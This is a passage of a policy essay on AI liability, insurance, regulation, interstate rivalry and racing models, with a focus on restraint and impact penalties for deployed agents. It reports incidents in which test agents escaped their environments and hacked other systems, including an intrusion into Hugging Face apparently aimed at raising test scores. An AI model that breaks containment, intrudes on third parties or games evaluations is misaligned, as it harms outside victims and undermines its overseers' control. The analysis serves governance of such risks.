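The product liability bill also treats the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. If a developer ships an agent with a switch that turns off its penalty, it can hardly claim that it couldn't foresee customers using the switch. It might remove the switch or charge more for using it. Both bills would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to others, so the developer couldn't make its customers accept the risk.

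The AI LEAD Act, a proposed US federal law, would create product liability for AI systems. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a deployer might be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. A deployer would then have a reason to check whether the developer could pay.

### The law in December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Victims don't have to prove that the company was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link when a claim is plausible but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

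The directive covers only some of the damage an agent might do to strangers' files. Only individuals can claim, and they can claim for lost data only if they did not use it for professional purposes. A family could sue the manufacturer if an agent deleted their photographs, but a company would need some other legal basis to sue over overwritten files.

The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to bring claims based on fault. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after agents caused harm, including during testing and before any commercial release.

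*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act in the United States would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, the people customers have least reason to protect. Its sponsors released the text as a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Much would depend on the word "unintended", since an agent that overwrites files as a side effect would probably qualify, while one that carries out a harmful instruction might not. The clause also places liability on developers even when an operator chose the setting. Another bill, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers whose systems harm them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*), but neither bill is law.

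### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a testing environment and accessed Hugging Face's servers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. This intrusion, after which OpenAI built its test of overreach, is close to an ideal case for liability because the victim knew what had happened and could name the company responsible.

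Even so, Hugging Face did not go to court. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the agents' full activity records and to commit $100 million in computing power so that the Hugging Face community could build cyber defenses. When Constantin (2026) reported the demands on July 27 in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, OpenAI had agreed to neither. There appears to be no public report of a payment since. Hugging Face may have preferred a public request to years of litigation against a much larger company in its own industry.

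On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws. It alleged that about 700 agents had joined the attack to get data that would improve their test scores, and that OpenAI had run the test without its usual filters against high-risk hacking. LASST claimed standing because it had diverted staff and money to deal with the incident (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

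LASST asked for a court order barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorization, but not for damages. Its founder told Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, that such an order might lead the whole industry to change how it develops models. An order could deter future intrusions, but it wouldn't make OpenAI bear the cost of this one. In terms of the first example, q may have been close to zero even though the cause of the accident was known and OpenAI could pay. OpenAI did also suffer bad publicity and have to improve its controls.

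### Character.AI

Liability has reached a company with far fewer resources, Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and companions. Families sued it over the deaths of minors who used its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of one mother's case proceed, including product liability claims, and in January 2026 the company and its codefendant, Google, agreed to settle that case and several others. The victims were identifiable and had left records of their conversations. They were also users of the product, so these cases provide little evidence about liability for harm to third parties.

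A judgment can exceed everything a company owns. If a chatbot company's assets would sell for $30 million, a possible judgment of $200 million would deter it no more than one of $30 million. Buyers in bankruptcy sales usually take the assets free of earlier claims, so a product can stay on the market after the company liable for its harm has gone bankrupt, though the new owner is liable for any harm it causes after the sale.

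### When insurance makes operators careful

An insurer can pay losses that its client can't. Insurance may also make the client more careful, depending on how much of the client's behavior the insurer can see. The table shows expected yearly costs under strict liability for the same operator with 300,000 in assets, assuming that every victim sues and that insurers charge exactly the losses they expect to pay.

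| | Careless | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 15,000 | 23,000 |
| Full cover, premium depends on care | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| Full cover, same premium for everyone | 50,000 | 70,000 |

If insurance is optional, this operator is careless and buys none, because seven tenths of a full premium would pay for losses that it could otherwise leave to its victims. If the law requires full cover and the insurer can check for care, caution is cheaper than carelessness by 20,000. If the insurer can't check, caution doesn't lower the premium, so every operator is careless and the premium settles at 50,000. The incentive for caution is then weaker than it was without insurance, when caution saved the operator 12,000.

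Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, also concludes that mandatory cover improves care when insurers can observe it and weakens care when they can't. Such requirements may also keep parties with few assets out of worthwhile activities.

Insurance also depends on liability. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that companies have no reason to insure against harm they don't expect to pay for. If a state required insurance without making companies liable, premiums wouldn't reflect the risk, because insurers would rarely have to pay.

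Some insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for several other kinds of policy. An exclusion returns the risk to the operator. This gives operators who can pay damages more reason to be cautious, but it doesn't help people harmed by operators who can't.

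New policies cover some of the gap. In 2025 the startup Armilla began offering insurance through Lloyd's of London against losses from AI systems that perform worse than expected. A policy that compares an agent with its earlier performance may pay nothing if the agent has been careless from the start. Another startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, audits agents against a safety standard and links insurance to the results. This comes closer to tying premiums to care, but a pass-or-fail certificate gives an agent's operator no reason to go beyond the minimum.

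No insurance policy appears to offer a discount for an impact penalty yet. Like any outside tester, an insurer would have to check how the agent measures impact as well as how heavily the penalty is weighted. Restrictions on which systems an agent can reach would be easier to verify, so insurers will probably reward those first.

### Charging for disasters that nobody could pay for

No insurer could cover a disaster that killed a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer, and as Weil writes in Noema, the company would have no further financial reason to care how much worse the disaster might be. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay for such risks before a disaster happens, by adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller, related accident.

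Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing 100 billion in harm, an expected loss of 1 million. A developer with 1 billion in assets would expect to pay only 10,000 of that loss. Suppose the same weakness also gives the model a 1% chance of causing a small accident. Punitive damages of 99 million for the small accident would add 990,000 to the developer's expected payment, bringing it to the full 1 million. The developer would then gain as much from reducing the catastrophic risk as if it could pay for the catastrophe, provided that a lower risk also meant lower punitive damages.

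The full proposal combines these damages with strict liability and mandatory insurance. The insurance requirement would scale with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026), which hosted a talk by Weil in February. A cautious insurer might then refuse to cover a model, in which case the developer could not deploy it. Much of this would require changing the law. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* notes that current US law requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages.

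The formula also requires courts to estimate risks that nobody has measured. If the true chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, the award would be about a tenth of what it should be. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* proposes that safety researchers lay the groundwork for such estimates, but opposing experts could still differ by a factor of ten or more.

Developers might also prevent the small accidents without making the disaster less likely. In the example, halving the chance of the small accident would halve the expected punitive damages, even if the catastrophic risk stayed the same. Weil concedes this in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and answers that awards should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated. Punitive damages would then be highest for accidents that a developer could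 prevent only by fixing the cause they share with the disaster. This is sensible, but the court would also have to estimate the correlation.

Some disasters may come without any smaller accident first, and then courts would have no earlier case in which to award the damages. Weil accepts this limit in a post for the Institute for Law & AI and adds another. A laboratory that develops the most advanced AI may lead its rivals to move faster and take less care, but courts couldn't reasonably make it pay for the harm those rivals then cause.

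Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung conclude that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators act. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the core problem. Liability does have one advantage over a rule that prescribes particular safeguards, since it gives operators a reason to prevent damage that whoever wrote the rule never foresaw. Impact penalties are also meant to prevent unforeseen damage.

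### Harm that no plaintiff can trace

Liability works best when one agent does a lot of damage to one victim. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who can't pay from "disappearing defendants", whom nobody sues. AI agents make it easy for their operators to disappear in this sense. If 10,000 operators each run an agent that costs a public database an extra 20 a year, its maintainers lose 200,000 a year, but no single operator is worth suing.

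Liability is harder still to establish when the harm is statistical. Suppose 10% of 100,000 small businesses lose some data in an ordinary year, and careless agents raise this to 11%. The extra 1,000 losses cost 3,000 each, or 3 million in total. But 11,000 businesses have lost data, and none of them knows whether it would have lost it anyway. The chance that an agent caused any given loss is 1 in 11, about 9%. Civil courts usually require that the defendant more likely than not caused the loss, so all 11,000 claims would fail. The agents would have to more than double the ordinary rate of loss before a typical victim could win.

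Courts could instead award each business an eleventh of its loss, about 273. The total would be right, but few businesses would sue for 273 on their own. Even in a class action, the court would have to divide the bill among operators. In a 1980 case about the drug DES, California's Supreme Court allowed plaintiffs who couldn't identify the manufacturer to recover from several manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. Under that rule, 1,000 equally large operators would each owe 3,000. The victims would get their money, but an operator that prevented all of its own agents' damage would reduce the total by 3,000 and its own bill by only 3.

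Records of which agent made each change would help with damaged files, because some losses that would otherwise show up only in statistics could be traced to a particular agent. They would help much less with a gradual loss of human influence. A translator whose clients switch to agents may know exactly which company's agents took the work, but the law does not generally treat losing customers to a competitor as an injury.

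## Regulation and rivalry between states

A regulator can act without a plaintiff. It can require every operator to limit its agents' side effects, and it can inspect those agents even if no victim ever learns whose agent did the damage. Because the rule applies to all operators, those that obey it lose nothing to competitors that also obey it.

In the earlier market where customers couldn't tell careful agents from careless ones, a job cost the operator 9 with a careful agent and 6.5 with a careless one, and the price fell to 7. If the law makes every operator use careful agents, no operator can charge less than 9 without losing money. Operators that keep their margin of 0.5 charge 9.5, so customers pay for the caution. Customers who value a careful job at only 9 stop hiring agents, so the industry may shrink, but careless operators no longer drive out careful ones.

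The rule also makes cheating more profitable. An operator that secretly switches off its agents' penalty while charging 9.5 earns 3 per job instead of 0.5, or an extra 250,000 a year on 100,000 jobs. If inspectors catch one violator in ten each year, the fine must exceed 2.5 million to deter this. Many small operators couldn't pay that much. Liability has the same problem, but a regulator can also bar operators from the market. Even higher fines may backfire, since very harsh penalties can favor operators that only appear to comply.

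### Restraint as a license to sell

Some AI agents are legal to sell only if they are limited. An operator that refuses the limit can't sell an agent at all, so its gain t from accepting the limit is everything it earns in that market.

In Utah, for example, a state-approved pilot began on October 5, 2026, in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Under the terms described in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

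A rival whose AI could prescribe anything would have a more capable product but would not have permission to sell it. Each stage of the pilot needs less of a physician's time than the one before, so Nolla also has a reason to be careful early on, provided that the state would stop the pilot or hold it back if the reviews went badly.

The stages give only moderate evidence of safety. If none of the first 100 patients suffers a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. That limit may be low enough for creams, but it wouldn't be for drugs that can kill.

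The pilot restrains a deployed agent with a list of permitted actions, not an impact penalty. A list is easy to inspect, and no reward can outweigh it. But it also blocks every useful treatment that isn't on it, and someone has to write it in advance, which is practical for acne but much less so for an agent that works across a company's files. Most of the harm from a badly chosen cream would fall on the patient, so a drug whose overuse harms other people, such as an antibiotic that breeds resistant bacteria, would better test whether licensing protects outsiders.

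### When strict rules spread

If one state requires restraint and another doesn't, operators may move to the second. The political scientist David Vogel argued in *Trading Up* (1995) that the opposite often happens. US law lets California set stricter car emission limits than the federal ones and lets other states adopt them. California's market was too large for carmakers to give up, and its standards spread well beyond the state. Vogel called this the *California effect*. Its opposite, the "Delaware effect", is named after the state where many American companies incorporate for its favorable corporate law while doing business elsewhere.

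Whether rivalry between states weakens or strengthens regulation depends largely on whether a firm can escape a rule and still reach the same customers. A carmaker can't avoid California's emissions rules by building its cars in Ohio, because the rules apply to cars sold in California. A rule on how a factory operates is easier to escape, since the firm can move the factory and ship the goods back. Vogel also stresses politics. In the 1980s, German carmakers that already built cleaner cars for the American market backed stricter European standards because their competitors were less ready for them.

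Even if a strictly regulated market is worth staying in, an operator may use unrestrained agents elsewhere. Suppose restraint costs $2 per job, and the operator does a million jobs a year outside the strict market. Using restrained agents for those jobs too would cost it $2 million a year. If maintaining a second, unrestrained version costs $5 million a year, the operator will use the restrained version everywhere. If it costs $10,000, the operator will run both versions, and the strict rule will affect only the agents used in the strict market.

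A second version of a car can require separate engineering and testing, while a second version of an agent may need only a different value of λ depending on the customer's address. The California effect is therefore likely to be weak for impact penalties that operators can adjust. It should be stronger for restraint that a developer builds into a model during training, because training a separate model for each market would be very expensive.

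A laboratory could avoid a limit on training by moving abroad, much as a factory can move to avoid local rules. A government can prevent this by making access to its customers depend on how the developer trained the model, wherever the training took place. Deployed agents are also difficult to regulate because they act over the internet. An agent sold in a lax state can overwrite files on a server in a strict one, so the strict state can't prevent all such damage with a rule that covers only agents sold within its borders.

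### The law in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers already in force. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*). Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Systemic risks are large-scale, such as risks to public safety or society as a whole, and an agent that overwrites a few strangers' files falls far below that scale.

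Bloomberg reported on December 4, according to Reuters, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to such testing because it exempts research, The Next Web reported in October. If they are right, the Act covers an agent once customers use it but not while the company is testing it, even though the agent can harm outsiders in both cases.

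Members of the US Congress have proposed three major bills, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Law or bill | Who tests the model | Main requirement | Direct limit on a deployed agent's ordinary side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer; the Commission can also evaluate | Reduce systemic risks, report incidents | No |
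| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | No |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Government approval before release | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Meet government safety standards | Possible, if the standards include one |

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Representative Jay Obernolte's original version, from July, aimed to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revision, like the other two bills, leaves stronger state laws in place, so the California effect remains possible within the United States. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors emphasize this. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not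 a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

The MONITOR Act would make restraint a condition for selling the most advanced models. Hashim and colleagues note that the Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Its sponsor, Senator Adam Schiff, had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the law should require all AI companies to have independent monitors inside them.

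The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep to them. The center could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Apart from emergency orders to halt a model, most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months.

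None of these measures limits how much a deployed agent may disturb the world. The bills mostly require tests, disclosure and permission, and the bounds in the SAFE AI Act apply to what developers build. Apart from its clause on developers' liability to third parties, that bill's safety standards come closest to such a limit. A standard could, for example, allow an agent to make unauthorized changes in no more than 5% of office tasks. All eleven models in the SABench study would have failed it, since the lowest rate of such changes was 5.5% of runs.

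Testing a model before release also can't guarantee that operators will run it with the tested settings. As with certificates, someone would have to check that they do, and there are far more operators than frontier developers.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam proposed a more direct limit. He wanted the FRONTIER Act to cover model containment, Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Containment restricts what an agent can reach without changing what it prefers to do. It would protect outsiders from agents under test, but an agent that manages a client's email needs access to that email, so containment can't block it.

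### Rules that suit large companies

Large firms may want regulation because it hurts their smaller rivals more. An audit costing 2 million a year would take 0.02% of revenue from a company with revenue of 10 billion, but 20% from one with revenue of 10 million. Fines can also hit small firms harder. For a developer with a yearly turnover of €10 million, the AI Act's maximum fine of €15 million is more than a year's revenue.

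David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called proposals by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). Sacks argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the rules don't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

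Safety advocates reply that small models carry risks too, particularly ones that users can download and strip of their safeguards. Lawmakers can also scale the duties to the size of the developer, as the original FRONTIER Act did. The objection has less force against impact penalties than against audits, because the burden of a penalty is mostly lost work, which grows with the number of jobs. A penalty that reduces output by 5% therefore burdens small and large operators in proportion to their size. Proving that the penalty works costs the same for an operator of any size, however, so a regulator could help small operators by testing a few standard agents that anyone may use.

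A company may ask for regulation to harm its rivals, or because it would prefer to be careful but can't afford to be careful alone, and so wants a rule that binds everyone. The details of what it asks for can help distinguish the two motives. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Anthropic then said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

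That episode supports a different suspicion from Sacks's. Rules too weak to restrain anyone would suit a large company at least as well as rules that only large companies can afford to follow, and the weak rules might keep stronger ones from passing.

### Racing for a prize that is worth less than nothing

A firm has the most reason to want a common rule when it is in a race it would rather not run. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models such a race between developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of developing AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe.

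They find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely once AGI arrives. Suppose, for simplicity, that a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total spending on speed, which is 10 units. A single firm is already certain to win, so spending more on speed can't raise its chance. If there are two equal firms and one moves another unit from safety to speed, its chance rises from 50% to 55%. If there are ten, the same move raises it from 10% to 18%. Each of the ten also benefits less often from safety, because its precautions matter only if its own system arrives first.

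More surprisingly, above a critical market size, firms race to reach AGI even though the expected value of winning is negative. Below that size, it is positive. Suppose the winner gains 10 if there is no catastrophe, and every firm loses 100 if there is one, whoever caused it. With a 15% chance of catastrophe, the winner expects 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. But a firm that stays out while a rival wins expects −15, because it shares the risk of catastrophe and gets no prize. Two equal firms that both race expect −10.75 each, which is worse than the 0 they would get if both stopped but better than the −15 from stopping alone.

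Dziuda gives the same explanation in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, saying that a firm that would suffer from the catastrophe anyway "may as well participate" and hope to win. If one firm credibly commits to moving slowly, its competitors have less need to hurry.

In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. With few firms, extra resources may go into safety as well as speed, so a limit on computing power could do harm. Consolidation or a cautious public project can help in some conditions, but consolidation would also give a few companies even more influence over the rules.

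*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which builds on economists' models of patent races, calls competitive underinvestment in safety a familiar mechanism. The recent models differ in when firms can stop. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a full pause to a full race, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible once the more advanced firm's capabilities exceed the safe level.

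In that model, tied firms pause if they are only slightly past the safe level and race if they are far past it. One reason is that firms further past the safe level would have to pause for longer. If the safe level rises by half a unit a year, a firm a quarter of a unit past it waits six months, while a firm two units past it waits four years. The added danger also levels off as firms move further past the safe level, so a firm already far past it loses less by going further. Faster safety research shortens the wait, but racing remains a possible equilibrium even when the safe level rises almost as fast as the firms can advance.

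These models concern restraint in AI development, where the first developer to succeed wins a large prize and a disaster harms every competitor. The market for deployed agents usually lacks both features. Many operators can profit at once, and an agent that overwrites a stranger's files does not harm its own operator. The argument that firms want a common rule to protect themselves is therefore weaker for side effects, except where agents harm one another's operators.

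### Slowing down alone

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling it very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

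The pause probably delays dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. Research continues during the pause, so the next model starts later but with better methods. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates a median delay of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait recurs with every model, so the delays add up. Lifland projects that waiting 14 days each time throughout the coming acceleration of AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. By the same projection, the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would postpone the first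 by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the model from Lifland's group and find that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days.

All of these figures depend on one uncertain model of future progress, and they measure delay rather than safety. Six weeks spent protecting an AI model from thieves could be worthwhile even if the dangerous capabilities arrived on schedule. Some critics regard the 14 days as hopelessly inadequate, including Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

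Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic for the announcement. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. AI stocks had fallen in September, when the heads of several laboratories called for an industry-wide slowdown. A few hours' trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but the rise is consistent with investors expecting a short delay to cost little. If they did expect that, the episode doesn't show whether a company could afford a restraint that cost a lot.

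Amodei believes that a careful company can lead others to be more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Restraint can therefore benefit a company without relying on customers, but only through practices that scarce and mobile researchers care about. An office-supplies firm that lowers the penalty on its purchasing agent's side effects is unlikely to lose staff over it.

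Amodei doesn't think leading by example is enough, and concludes that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". On the same day, November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control. The laboratories had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but VandeHei and Allen found that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject, there were still no new laws or real enforcement.

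*Pacing the Frontier*, signed by 1,386 people at frontier AI companies in July 2026, said that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a joint slowdown. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin likewise says the companies see a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage.

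These statements are good evidence that developers feel competitive pressure, since the developers cite it as a reason for decisions they regret. But the statements all concern how fast companies build models, and an industry could agree to slow down and still sell agents with no limits on their side effects.

### Refusing a government customer

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department tested the developer's restraint over a system already in use. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026 the department demanded freedom to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree.

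Amodei refused in a public statement the day before the deadline. He argued that current AI wasn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law didn't yet address what AI makes possible. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth moved to declare the company a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. The label restricts purchases by defense contractors as well as by the department.

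The contract was small for Anthropic, but its executives told the court, after the company sued in March, that the government's actions, including the label, could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in late March, while an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation.

Rivals were ready to supply the department. xAI had already accepted its standard, and within hours of the deadline OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models for classified work. OpenAI said that its contract permitted all lawful uses but also protected against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After public criticism, it strengthened the wording on surveillance. How much those protections restrain the department depends on who interprets them. A developer that reserves the right to refuse a lawful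 use has more control than one whose contract mostly refers to existing law.

This case is worse for the argument about competition than a market that ignores restraint, because the government was both a customer and the authority that could punish the supplier. That made t, the operator's gain from restraint, negative for any contractor that might have run Claude under Anthropic's terms. The department could also get comparable models elsewhere, so Anthropic's refusal didn't deny it AI. At most, the refusal influenced the terms OpenAI negotiated.

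Anthropic survived the refusal. Claude reached the top of Apple's US app chart the next day, and by September the company was preparing to go public at a valuation of over a trillion dollars. Some of the new users probably admired the decision, but strong models explain much more of the valuation. A smaller supplier that depended on military work might not have survived.

Unlike an impact penalty, usage restrictions forbid certain purposes, so a surveillance system that obeyed its operator perfectly and damaged no files would still violate them. A military customer might accept a penalty on stray damage, which can harm its own side, but probably not one on gaining influence, which is usually the goal of its missions.

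### Rivals with no common regulator

Companies within one country can ask their government for a common rule, but governments have no higher authority to ask. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by RAND, models the United States and China as two players. In the simplest version, both countries get the highest economic growth if they cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of a first strike makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes accumulating risks that threaten both, such as misuse or loss of control.

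The size of the shared risk affects what two states need in order to stop racing. In the earlier example, with a 15% chance of catastrophe, a state that raced alone would expect −6.5, so it would rather stop if it could trust its rival to stop too. The states then need only a way to reassure each other. With a 5% chance, racing alone is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so each state prefers to race even if the other stops. Yet two racing states expect −0.25 each and would both be better off stopping, which is worth 0. They then need an agreement that punishes whoever breaks it. Governments that disagree about the risk may therefore disagree about whether they need reassurance or enforcement.

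Either kind of agreement requires inspection. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verifying research slows the race during development but makes the final stage, when one side may try to break out and win, less stable. Sharing the prize reduces the incentive to be first. According to Amodei's essay, the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

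The disagreement over unilateral restraint is largely about China. Amodei opposes a full stop to AI development because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Lifland argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than that lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. If Lifland is right about the time required, a domestic law like the SAFE AI Act could keep cautious American companies from falling behind their American competitors, but could leave most of the problem between countries unsolved.

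At least in civilian work, limits on deployed agents weaken a state less against its rivals than limits that slow its growth. A rule that reduces the output of a country's agents by a fixed 2% leaves the country 2% behind a rival without the rule, whereas a limit that lowers growth from 5% to 3% a year leaves it nearly 18% behind after a decade. A government could therefore require commercial agents to respect strangers' files without weakening the country much, unless the rule also stopped those agents from winning foreign markets.

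States would find it very hard to enforce an agreement on impact penalties for military agents. A penalty weight is a number in classified software, so it is easier to hide than a large training run, which needs data centers full of specialized chips. A state that had agreed to keep the weight high could lower it on the first day of a war.
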